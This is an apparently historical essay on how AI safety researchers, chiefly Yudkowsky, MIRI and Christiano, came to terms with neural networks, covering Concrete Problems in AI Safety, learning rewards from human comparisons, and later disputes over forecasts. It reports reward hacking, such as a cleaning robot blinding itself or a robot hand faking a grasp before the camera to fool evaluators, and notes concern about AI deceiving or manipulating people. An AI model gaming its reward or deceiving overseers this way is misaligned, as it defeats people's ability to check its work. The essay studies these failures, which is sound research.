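Some of the evidence about what people expected comes from memory, and is weaker than what they wrote at the time. Yudkowsky introduced his summary of the 2008 debate with "As I recall and as I understood", and Hanson corrected parts of it. Years later, Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. He may have had a particular group in mind, but two public forecasting sites put the chance at about 65% just before the match. Forecasters had good reason to favour AlphaGo by then, because Silver and colleagues had published its result against Fan Hui in January 2016. Their paper is better evidence of surprise, since it reported that people had thought a win over a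 professional was at least a decade away.

Yudkowsky's post from the week of the match is contemporaneous evidence of a change in MIRI's plans. He wrote that a superhuman system that still had bugs would matter only if AGI arrived with little or no self-improvement, and that MIRI was "only just starting to turn our attention to those" scenarios.

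## Safety research turns to neural networks, 2015 to 2020

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would spend at least a year on a new question: what if methods similar to the machine learning of the time produced AGI? MIRI chose this question because it thought recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple neural networks could be very powerful and general. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind were taking up similar questions, and some could test their ideas on real networks.

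Many of these people thought that neural networks might lead to AGI and that nobody yet knew how to make such an AGI safe. Some responded by looking for safer ways to train networks. MIRI's leaders soon went back to looking for an alternative to neural networks, but by the end of 2020 they had largely given up on the one they had hoped for.

### AGI without new insights

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who was finishing a PhD in learning theory at Berkeley, argued for doing safety research on neural networks. He called AGI "prosaic" if developers could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, for instance by running known training methods with far more computing power. He thought the chance of prosaic AGI was more than 10%, and that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

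A chance of just over 10% sounds like a weak reason to put prosaic AGI first. Part of Christiano's answer was about timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and thought that AGI arriving so soon was much more likely to be prosaic. With some invented figures, suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that half of the early cases but only a tenth of the later ones are prosaic. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then

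0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%.

If work on the early cases counts ten times as much, prosaic AGI's share of the total value is

(10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 39%.

He also thought people could start work immediately, since nobody had a plausible approach for any version of prosaic AGI. He argued that waiting to learn the details would help less than it seemed. If four designs are equally likely and each needs a completely different safety method, a team that picks one now has a one in four chance of picking correctly, so knowing the design in advance would make its work at most four times as productive.

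Christiano disagreed with the older view on two points. Yudkowsky had written in 2007 that an idea won't work until somebody knows it will, but Christiano thought that learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of thought. He also rejected the view, held by some MIRI researchers, that people can align only an AI they understand deeply. To show that other AIs can't be aligned, the researchers would have to rule out every possible solution, and he thought their argument was nowhere near doing that. If they were right, he wanted strong evidence, because people would then have to rely on agreements between developers to prevent a catastrophe.

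He agreed with them about the danger. His example was an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might begin by making cheaper widgets and go on to manipulate people and influence governments, and nobody knew how to train it to do what its shareholders wanted instead of raising a number. His reply to MIRI is a good reason to try to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that anybody will solve it in time.

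Christiano's forecast about methods has held up well, since developers built the large language models that followed mostly by scaling up known techniques. He had expected them to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, however, and developers first train these models to predict text.

### The cleaning robot

Christiano had already helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which presented safety as a set of ordinary machine-learning problems. His co-authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky at MIRI in 2013. Steinhardt afterwards advised MIRI to talk about avoiding unacceptable errors, and the paper takes a similar approach. It is about "accidents", and the six researchers thought that extreme scenarios involving superintelligence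 could lead to needless speculation.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed five problems and illustrated them with a robot that cleans an office. One of the problems is side effects. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. Suppose it gets 10 points for moving the box and loses 0.1 for every second it takes. The direct route takes 10 seconds and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 15. The direct route scores 9 and the detour scores 8.5, so the robot breaks the vase.

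The designer could take away points for broken vases, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. Under a more general rule, the robot might lose 2 points for every other object that isn't as it was at the start. Breaking the vase then scores only 7, so the robot goes round. But if somebody moves a chair in the meantime, the robot also loses 2 points for that, and would gain by spending up to 20 seconds putting the chair back. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This solves the chair problem, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is holding something heavy. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a change. A spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes it.

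Another problem is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can disable its vision. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean up. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot might pour the bleach down the drain.

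The researchers thought these failures had common causes and were not just individual designers' careless mistakes. One such cause was that a robot can only check the state of an office through imperfect sensors. They suggested several partial remedies. One was to cap the reward, but the robot could still reach the cap by closing its eyes. Another was a "trip wire", a deliberate loophole that people watch to see whether the system uses it, although a capable enough system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

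The robot with its eyes closed makes the same kind of mistake as Yudkowsky's AI that fills the galaxy with smiley faces, but researchers can study the robot's mistake in a small simulation. Such experiments can't show whether a remedy that works on a weak system will also work on a powerful one, which was Yudkowsky's main worry in 2008.

*Concrete Problems* contains no new experiments, and the researchers called many of their proposals preliminary. But the paper's list of problems was still in use in 2024, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* used it, along with the cleaning robot example, to explain how AI systems can cause accidents.

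### Learning a goal from comparisons

Careful human judgement is too expensive to give after everything a system does, which was another of the five problems. One suggestion was to train a model to predict the human's judgement and use its predictions as the reward. A year later Christiano and Amodei tried this with researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used two networks, one that acts and one that predicts rewards. Three processes run at the same time:

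1. The acting network tries things out, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the choices so far.

The third process needs a rule that turns rewards into choices. Let R₁ be the total reward that the predictor gives to all the moments in clip 1, and R₂ the total for clip 2. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

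P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. The error is −ln of the probability the predictor gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. Backpropagation makes a larger correction in the second case, lowering clip 1's total and raising clip 2's. Elo ratings, like those of the Go programs, work in much the same way.

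People sometimes click the wrong button, even when the better clip is obvious. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the probability to 0.9 × P + 0.05. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, this adjustment reduces the error from about 10 to about 3, so a single mistake affects the predictor less.

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system. With 700 human comparisons per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. It did worse on the seven Atari games that DeepMind had used in 2013, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it beat a standard method that was given the real score. People tended to reward any progress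 towards passing another car, while the game gives points only for passing one.

The best-known experiment used a task with no built-in score. The team trained a simulated robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons between short clips of its behavior. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The clips totaled between 30 and 60 minutes, roughly 1% of that experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which mainly rewarded rolling backwards. This formula also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

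A backflip suits this method because people can recognise a good one even if they can't say exactly which movements it needs. But the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so this experiment is weaker evidence about untrained users than the tests with known scores, most of which used contractors. The method also needs a predictor that can represent the goal. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports teaching the same robot a double backflip with 300 comparisons. A predictor that looked only at the present moment failed because it couldn't count how many times the robot had turned over.

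Christiano and colleagues used an approach like Hibbard's from 2001, in which a machine learns from people what to value and its behaviour is reinforced accordingly. Hibbard relied on the happiness in people's faces, but Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge the machine's behaviour. Asking for judgements throughout training makes a wrong goal easier to correct, but a powerful AI could still change people to make them easier to satisfy, a flaw Hibbard admitted in 2012.

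The experiments also produced small versions of the old failures. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training on Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and endlessly hit the ball back and forth. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the predictor had to estimate rewards for situations nobody had judged, and its estimates were sometimes too high. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved this by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

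Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt in 2013 that an AI would have good reason to learn what makes people say yes, including ways of fooling them. The robot hand learned to fool people without any plan to deceive them, because training rewarded whatever looked right. The added lines worked because the researchers could see what had gone wrong, so they would not help against a trick that nobody noticed.

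This experiment became one of the most influential in safety research. AI companies later used versions of its method to train chatbots. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him.

### MIRI's year of machine learning

Half of MIRI's team also published its plan in 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight research problems, one of which addresses the failure in the old story about tanks and the weather. If every tank in the training photographs stands under clouds, "it shows a tank" and "it was cloudy" explain the labels equally well. A better learner would keep both explanations, look for a picture on which they disagree, such as a tank in sunshine, and ask a person to label it. Christiano and colleagues' system similarly asked people about pairs of clips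 on which several reward predictors disagreed.

The learner can do this only if the right explanation is among those it considers. Taylor and colleagues also noted that neural networks are notoriously overconfident. They wanted much stronger guarantees than machine learning usually offers, such as a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain point, rather than that it would be right 95% of the time.

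Their version of the tank story has Soviet and American tanks instead of tanks and empty forest, which doesn't make the story more credible. But they give a better-sourced example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had trained a program to identify bugs on microscope slides, and it did remarkably well by using the bubbles on the slides. The staff had prepared each kind of bug on a different day, and bubble size varied from day to day.

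The plan overlaps a good deal with *Concrete Problems*, but it gives more attention to powerful systems that work against their operators. According to a comparison in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), *Concrete Problems* has no counterpart to one of the plan's eight problems, which is how to train systems that have no incentive to deceive people or compete with them for resources.

In its fundraising that year, MIRI described the plan as a bet on a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which AGI came soon and was built with technology not much more principled than deep learning. Christiano thought the same scenario was the natural place for research to start.

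MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that MIRI's staff now gave a moderately higher chance to AGI before 2035, partly because AlphaGo had shown how far existing techniques could go without a new conceptual breakthrough. They also thought it more likely that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the time. Yet MIRI cut back its machine-learning plan that same year. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says that the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and that the people doing it had moved on to other projects.

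This explanation fits how Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, scored its progress in 2016. On a scale from 1 to 5, he had predicted a 3 for both of the plan's main areas, but he gave them a 1 and a 2. He gave MIRI's work on logical uncertainty a 5. But the machine-learning work had started only that May, so this was a short trial.

### Looking for an alternative to gradient descent

MIRI instead began searching for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", in the words of its *2018 Update* (2018). These were meant to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that backpropagation makes possible. MIRI wanted a method as widely usable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It hoped to find parts of thinking that would be understandable to people "without being GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", meaning symbolic AI).

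Soares, under whose name the update appeared, thought people could reach AGI by trial and error without understanding what they were doing, because evolution had produced general intelligence that way. He didn't claim that neural networks would fail. His position was very different from that of Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 and 2008, and close to Christiano's view of what might work.

Soares used the same example to explain why he was afraid of the result. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want things that merely tended to go along with that, and who now eat ice cream and use birth control. Training a large network to pursue a goal might likewise produce a system that pursues something else. The comparison shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. Developers can also at least try to look inside a network and change their methods when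 they see a problem, which evolution could not do.

MIRI therefore expected little from making existing systems more robust. Even after major progress of that kind, it thought, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". By 2018 the two responses looked like this:

| Question | Christiano | MIRI's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Could known methods lead to AGI? | Yes, possibly | Yes, possibly |
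| Could people make that AGI safe? | Nobody has shown that they can't | Probably not, because it would be too opaque |
| What should researchers work on? | Safer ways to train networks | A transparent replacement for gradient descent |
| What would count as progress? | Methods that keep working as AI improves | Becoming less confused about basic concepts |

A replacement would also have had to compete with neural networks. MIRI wasn't trying to match them on speed or ease of use, and said its algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon. Developers in a hurry would have had a strong reason to keep using the faster method. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues had repeated Christiano's warning that if safety techniques don't keep up with AI's abilities, a large gap opens between what people can do safely and what they can do efficiently.

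MIRI kept most of the research private and used an example from arithmetic to explain why. If a room is between 3.9 and 4.1 metres long and between 2.9 and 3.1 metres wide, "interval arithmetic" gives an area between 11.31 and 12.71 square metres. Keeping track of both limits makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would happily have published an insight of that kind. It worried that its insights might instead resemble probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern image classifiers. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this risk. Because the research was private, people outside MIRI had almost no way to judge whether it was going well.

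### The end of the search

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because progress was too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since MIRI's spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to over $7.4 million in 2020, though part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

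MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about neural networks after the failure. They remained "quite pessimistic" about most other alignment proposals, and didn't expect their next projects to resemble the popular ones. Their pessimism was consistent with the failure, because failing to find a replacement for networks is no evidence that people can make networks safe. The failure does suggest that a replacement was unlikely to arrive in time, but MIRI published so little about what it had tried that it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

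Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others explored new ideas. MIRI had never been entirely united behind the search. In the same update, MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger summarized his work that year. His biggest project was a paper comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, all of them approaches to prosaic alignment.

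## The dispute over what the early writers got wrong, 2021 to 2026

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, a neural network trained mainly to predict text, could write working programs and discuss almost any subject. LessWrong readers went back to what Yudkowsky and others had written about neural networks in the 2000s and argued about how wrong it was. Most of the argument was about Yudkowsky, who had written the most and was by then calling for a ban on large training runs.

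### Yudkowsky on his own record

In late 2021 MIRI published long chat logs of Yudkowsky arguing with researchers who were more hopeful about alignment. One of them, Richard Ngo, asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said none especially came to mind, and that on his view of the future he wasn't supposed to know such things without "a rare flash of predictability".

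He also said that the progress of the GPT language models was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, because Amodei had more or less predicted it. But it didn't convince him that anybody could reach human-equivalent performance just by extending the same design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. That is about 1,700 times as many as the 175 billion in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

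Ngo wanted successful predictions as a sign that Yudkowsky's ideas about powerful AI were precise concepts and not just evocative metaphors. Yudkowsky replied that people should hold different kinds of ideas to different standards. Newton's theory of gravity helped astronomers find Neptune, but nobody expects such a discovery from probability theory. This is a reasonable defence of an abstract theory of how powerful AI would behave, but it doesn't cover claims about whether neural networks can reach AGI, which is an empirical question, as the existence of Neptune was.

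On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, Yudkowsky recalled telling people that stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, wouldn't get all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 "is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

In a listener's transcript in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, Yudkowsky also said he had expected a series of separate discoveries, the last of which would produce a clearly general intelligence. Instead, OpenAI had probably taken the design of GPT-3, used about 20 times as much computing power, and got a system that was perhaps just barely general. "That is not quite how I expected it to play out," he said. Both admissions are about how capable one type of network would become, and he made them without mentioning the posts of 2007 and 2008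 or explaining which part of his old reasoning had failed.

In his TED talk the following month, Yudkowsky makes no such admission. He says, "I consider myself to have failed" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), but he is talking about his attempt to start alignment research early enough to avoid a rush. He guesses that something smarter than humanity will arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Including zero is a big change from his position in 2008, because it means developers might already have every method they need.

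*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, makes the same assumption. Its announcement warns that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", which implies that those techniques could produce one. MIRI lists "grown, not crafted" among the core ideas it has spread with the book, meaning that developers train AI systems instead of designing how they think.

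### How to read the old posts

The most careful exchange about the posts took place in the comments on one of them, *The "Outside the Box" Box*, years after Yudkowsky wrote it. A critic pointed out that part of the post mocks people who were excited about neural networks, which had since done extremely well, and concluded that "Eliezer was wrong." A defender thought this was too simple, because Yudkowsky had been mocking people who judged a method by its marketing instead of its technical details.

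The critic then quoted half a dozen passages and asked how likely each would be if Yudkowsky expected networks to work, and how likely if he didn't. Suppose each passage is twice as likely to come from a doubter. If the six are independent, they make the odds 2⁶ = 64 to 1 in favour of doubt. But if they all come from one irritation with bad arguments, the odds are not much better than 2 to 1. The defender was in effect claiming that they aren't independent. That claim has some support, since several of the passages make nearly the same complaint about comparing networks to brains.

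Two of the passages they discussed are harder to read this way. One is Yudkowsky's remark that he was "no fan of neurons". The defender noted that Yudkowsky was replying to someone using Minsky's name who was defending *Perceptrons*. The critic answered that Yudkowsky wasn't just being polite to Minsky, because he had added that this "may be clearer from other posts".

The other is the running robot with about twenty artificial neurons. The defender cited it as proof that Yudkowsky could be enthusiastic about a neural network, but Yudkowsky liked it because its builders knew what every neuron did. The critic therefore saw it as another example of Yudkowsky preferring a kind of AI that lost to the opaque kind, and the critic seems right.

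The two ended up holding fairly similar views. The defender had meant only that the networks of 2007 didn't lead straight to the deep learning boom and that researchers needed other ideas as well, not that Yudkowsky foresaw the boom. The critic agreed but thought this was trivial, because supporters of networks also knew that existing ones hadn't produced AGI. The critic cared about which direction of research looked promising, and the defender conceded that the posts are evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of what would work, though not necessarily of what would be safe.

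Quintin Pope (2023) made a similar charge in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to another podcast interview. He cited one of the 2008 posts as a sign that Yudkowsky hadn't expected intelligence to emerge from networks, but added that, more precisely, the post rejects one argument for expecting it. A reader objected that only the second description was correct, and that the post had held up well. The reader wrote that someone who only made a network wider would not have reached AGI, because the way its parts are organised matters a great deal. The reply was that people had nevertheless been right to base their optimism on the brain.

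Pope also doubted that anything would soon replace the current approach. Researchers had tried learning rules modelled on biological neurons, networks with smaller learning processes built into their layers, and language models that rewrite their own training data. He wrote that these mostly don't work very well, and that the current methods are the best anyone has found after a lot of looking. This counts against the old hope that a more transparent method would turn up in time, but less so against Yudkowsky's 2023 position, which allowed for the possibility that there would be no further breakthroughs.

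Another defence concerns Yudkowsky's claim that an idea won't work until somebody knows it will. One reader argued that modern AI is really built by gradient descent rather than by people, and that gradient descent understands nothing and needs enormous amounts of data and computing power. That fits the view that building a mind without understanding it is *inefficient*. But Yudkowsky had written something stronger in 2007, and a very inefficient method can still produce a mind before other methods do.

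### A change of mind without an explanation

A commenter on MIRI's appeal for donations in late 2025 complained that Yudkowsky had switched from symbolic AI to deep learning without explaining when or why. The commenter remembered him saying in a Facebook group, in about 2015 or 2016, that symbolic approaches were more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Another reader called this "made up" and quoted his 2008 prediction that old-fashioned symbolic AI would fall short even on a computer the size of the moon. A third pointed out that many methods are neither deep learning nor old-fashioned symbolic AI, including evolutionary algorithms and programs that write other programs.

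On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, the commenter added a correction saying that some important details were wrong and that readers should treat the recollection as unreliable. An earlier question on LessWrong describes a similar memory in nearly the same words, so it may well come from the same person. Without these recollections, there is little reason to think Yudkowsky backed symbolic AI in the mid-2010s.

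But the complaint about the missing explanation still holds. Yudkowsky's 2017 post on AlphaGo, Soares's 2018 update for MIRI and the Fridman interview show the view changing, but none of them explains where the argument in *Artificial Addition* went wrong. When somebody asked on LessWrong what had changed Yudkowsky's mind, one reader guessed AlphaGo, based on a remark by a former or current MIRI employee, and another suggested the invention of transformers in 2017.

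Clara Collier, reviewing the 2025 book in *Asterisk*, gave Yudkowsky credit for admitting that he had been too sceptical of neural networks. She objected that MIRI's account of the danger had hardly changed since 2008, even though the systems had changed completely.

### Whether the mistake matters

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, said in reply to the fundraiser comment that this was no accident. Speaking for himself, he said Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. The choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux", meaning the case for danger didn't depend on it. He argued that any system capable enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe, and that opaque networks made the problem worse.

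Sabien compared Yudkowsky's guesses about methods to guesses about the middle of a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. People know Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its moves. However, they know this because it has played a huge number of games, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Another commenter argued that MIRI claims superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, which is much more specific than claiming it would be hard to make safe. To judge the specific claim, the commenter said, people need to know how the machines will work, so a poor record of predicting that is a reason to trust MIRI less.

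*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes a broader case against Yudkowsky's forecasting, using old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions that lowered the author's opinion of his record. The author acknowledges that readers can't judge how representative these examples are without knowing how they were chosen. Selected examples can show that a forecaster made serious mistakes, but not how often.

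Some defenders go further than Sabien and say that Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks was always safety. The 2008 chapter supports them, because its "nightmare scenario" is that such methods succeed. One defender adds that Yudkowsky had the chance in 2010 to say that the machine learning of the time couldn't reach AGI even with a cleverer approach, and seems to have held back.

"Always" is wrong, though, because Yudkowsky's early objections to neural networks weren't mainly about safety. When he told the Extropians list in 1998 that connectionism was "flat wrong", he didn't mention safety, and his 2002 paper was mainly about what would work. The safety objection came later, and even the posts of 2007 and 2008 are mostly about whether networks would work.

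A self-described connectionist on LessWrong made the sharpest reply to this defence. The commenter wrote that saying other methods would have been safer doesn't help "if no other paradigms ever had a chance." MIRI's failure to find a replacement for gradient descent is only weak evidence for this, because very few people were looking for one.

The mistake affected what people worked on. MIRI spent its early years on how a designed AI could trust its own rewrites, which made sense if neural networks were unlikely to come first. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought networks had lost out to other approaches, but if they were likely to come first, somebody needed to study how to make them safe. Even if Sabien is right that the misjudgement leaves the argument for danger intact, it may have delayed more relevant research by several years. Whether the argument holds for real networks is a separate question,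 which researchers began to test around 2022.

### Could he have kept quiet on purpose?

The defender under *The “Outside the Box” Box* also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks early, he would probably have left it out of his public writing, because he thought they would be hard to make safe and wouldn't have wanted to encourage anybody. The defender didn't claim that this had happened, but the possibility makes it unclear how to judge Yudkowsky for not predicting their success.

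The idea is somewhat plausible, since MIRI began keeping most of its research private in 2018 for a similar reason. But the critic replied that a person with a dangerous secret can avoid the subject. Yudkowsky kept bringing it up, and ridiculed the hopes of people who liked neural networks. If he secretly shared those hopes, he was being dishonest and also drawing attention to what he wanted people to ignore.

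The critic also pointed out that he could have earned credit without revealing anything, by publishing a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text if the text includes enough random characters to prevent guessing. Once secrecy no longer matters, the author publishes the text, and anyone can run the program on it to check that it gives the same string.

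Yudkowsky isn't known to have done this, and the critic argued that its absence has to count against him a little. If a hashed prediction would make people think better of his foresight, then finding none should make them think slightly worse of it. With some invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that he secretly knew, and a 30% chance that he would have published a hash if he did. After nobody finds one, the chance that he knew is

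(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

The defender accepted this for an ideal reasoner but not for people with limited time, who might prefer to mark down only those who predicted wrongly, not those who said nothing. Either way, a secret prediction earns no credit, because nobody can check it. The theory also fits badly with what Yudkowsky did later. By 2023 there was no secret left to keep, and he had good reason to say that he had known, but he told Fridman that his intuition had been wrong.

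### Gwern's account of the timing

Yudkowsky told Fridman that he had been less right than Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist known for arguing that bigger networks would keep getting more capable. Gwern nevertheless defended him on LessWrong in 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had never denied that networks *could* work but, like practically everyone else on the site, had got the timing wrong.

Gwern had thought it obvious that neural networks could reach AGI, because human brains are networks, but he calls the artificial ones of 2008 "astonishingly unimpressive". Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the field who energetically promoted his laboratory's work, had nothing better to show than a win in a handwritten-digit contest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly writes that a decade earlier it was far from obvious that known methods would work as well as they have with much faster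 computers and much bigger datasets.

According to Gwern, only Shane Legg got the timing right, and he was partly lucky. His trend in computing power held up, but researchers have since dropped most of the brain-inspired modules that DeepMind was supposed to join together. Gwern thought Moravec had also done pretty well, but had expected too much of robots, set his dates too early and played down the importance of training.

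Gwern was harder on Amodei, who had suggested to MIRI in 2013 that powerful AI might just answer questions, in part by looking things up and reasoning about them transparently. A reader objected that language models had turned out rather like that, since by default they answer questions and don't act. Gwern replied that nothing inside a language model resembles looking things up in a database and applying logical rules. Both have a point, because the reader was describing the models' behavior in 2023 and Gwern was describing their inner workings.

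The weak part of Gwern's account is the claim that the mistake was only about timing. Yudkowsky told Fridman that he had expected stacks of transformers to stop short of AGI, which is a view about whether a method gets there rather than when. It is also too generous to say that everyone but Legg missed the possibility that a large enough learning network might be all that AGI required. Cannell was arguing for it in 2015, and Christiano was taking it seriously a year later.

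Cannell's side had a technical reason for changing its mind early. The self-described connectionist dates the change to some time between 2010 and 2014, and says it came from realising that gradient descent works well on networks with far more weights than they need. The old fear was that training would get stuck in a local minimum. A point where the slope is zero in every direction is a trap only if every direction curves upwards. If each direction had an independent, even chance of doing so, this would happen 1 time in 128 with the seven adjustable numbers of the 1985 XOR network, and about once in 10³⁰ with 100 numbers. Real directions aren't independent, so the true odds are different, but this rough calculation suggests why bigger networks could be *easier* to train.

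The connectionist thought many LessWrong readers had missed this because they still got their ideas about machine learning from Yudkowsky's old essays. Gwern similarly attributed the better forecast to reading the deep learning papers more closely than other people did.

### The record, question by question

The table gives each writer's answers with the year of the text they come from. Yudkowsky has two rows because his answers changed.

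| Writer | Would neural networks work? | When? | Could people make them safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965: yes, probably as the first ultraintelligent machine | 1965: more likely than not before 2000 | 1965: only if the machine is "docile enough" to explain how to control it |
| De Garis | 2001: yes, if not in his own project then in somebody else's | 1989: brainlike use within two generations | 1990: no, because the machine could alter its own morals |
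| Moravec | 1991: a fad that had stalled, though robots would learn | 1998: cheap hardware to match the brain in the 2020s | 1995: only through laws that he agreed were "unstable" |
| Bostrom | 1998: yes, by copying how the brain learns | 2008: less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 | 2014: brain-inspired AI might be the least safe kind |
| Hibbard | 2006: not without feedback, but reinforcement learning would | 2001: within about 100 years | 2001: yes, by training them to value human happiness |
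| Yudkowsky, before AlphaGo | 2008: people had given no good reason to expect it | 2008: no date, but start on safety even if AI is 30 years off | 2008: no, because they are opaque |
| Legg | 2009: yes, together with the brain's way of learning from rewards | 2009: most likely 2025, on average 2028 | 2009: no practical theory in time |
| Cannell | 2015: yes, with one general learning algorithm | 2015: a brain-sized network might soon be affordable | 2015: yes, by testing them in simulated worlds |
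| Christiano | 2016: more than a 10% chance without any new insight into intelligence | 2016: possibly within 15 years | 2016: nobody knew how, but nobody had shown it was impossible |
| Soares | 2018: possibly, by trial and error | 2017: MIRI staff raised their odds of AGI before 2035 | 2018: probably not, because they would be too opaque |
| Yudkowsky, after GPT-4 | 2023: yes, after at most about two more breakthroughs | 2023: nobody can calculate it | 2023: not with current methods |

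## The old safety objections tested on present models, 2022 to 2026

In 2013 Yudkowsky said that if he was wrong about how hard Friendly AI was, the most likely reason was transparency. Researchers can now start to check this by looking inside very capable networks. They can also test two other early claims, that values learned in training fail outside the training cases and that an AI needs readable code to improve itself. So far the evidence has weakened the claims about opacity and readable code, and mostly supports the one about values.

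### What researchers can read in a network

For years much of the interpretability field thought single neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping patterns.

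For example, two neurons can store three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, this gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, which is enough to distinguish them. But a person who looks only at the first neuron and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the second or the third concept is present. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a "sparse autoencoder", to separate the concepts, and studied that instead of the original network.

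In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this detour was mostly unnecessary. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

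Many of a neuron's jobs that look unrelated have a common origin. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy". As it grew, it also picked up "diy", and later the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines, and a stricter judge might call that a second job. The essay presents a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits.

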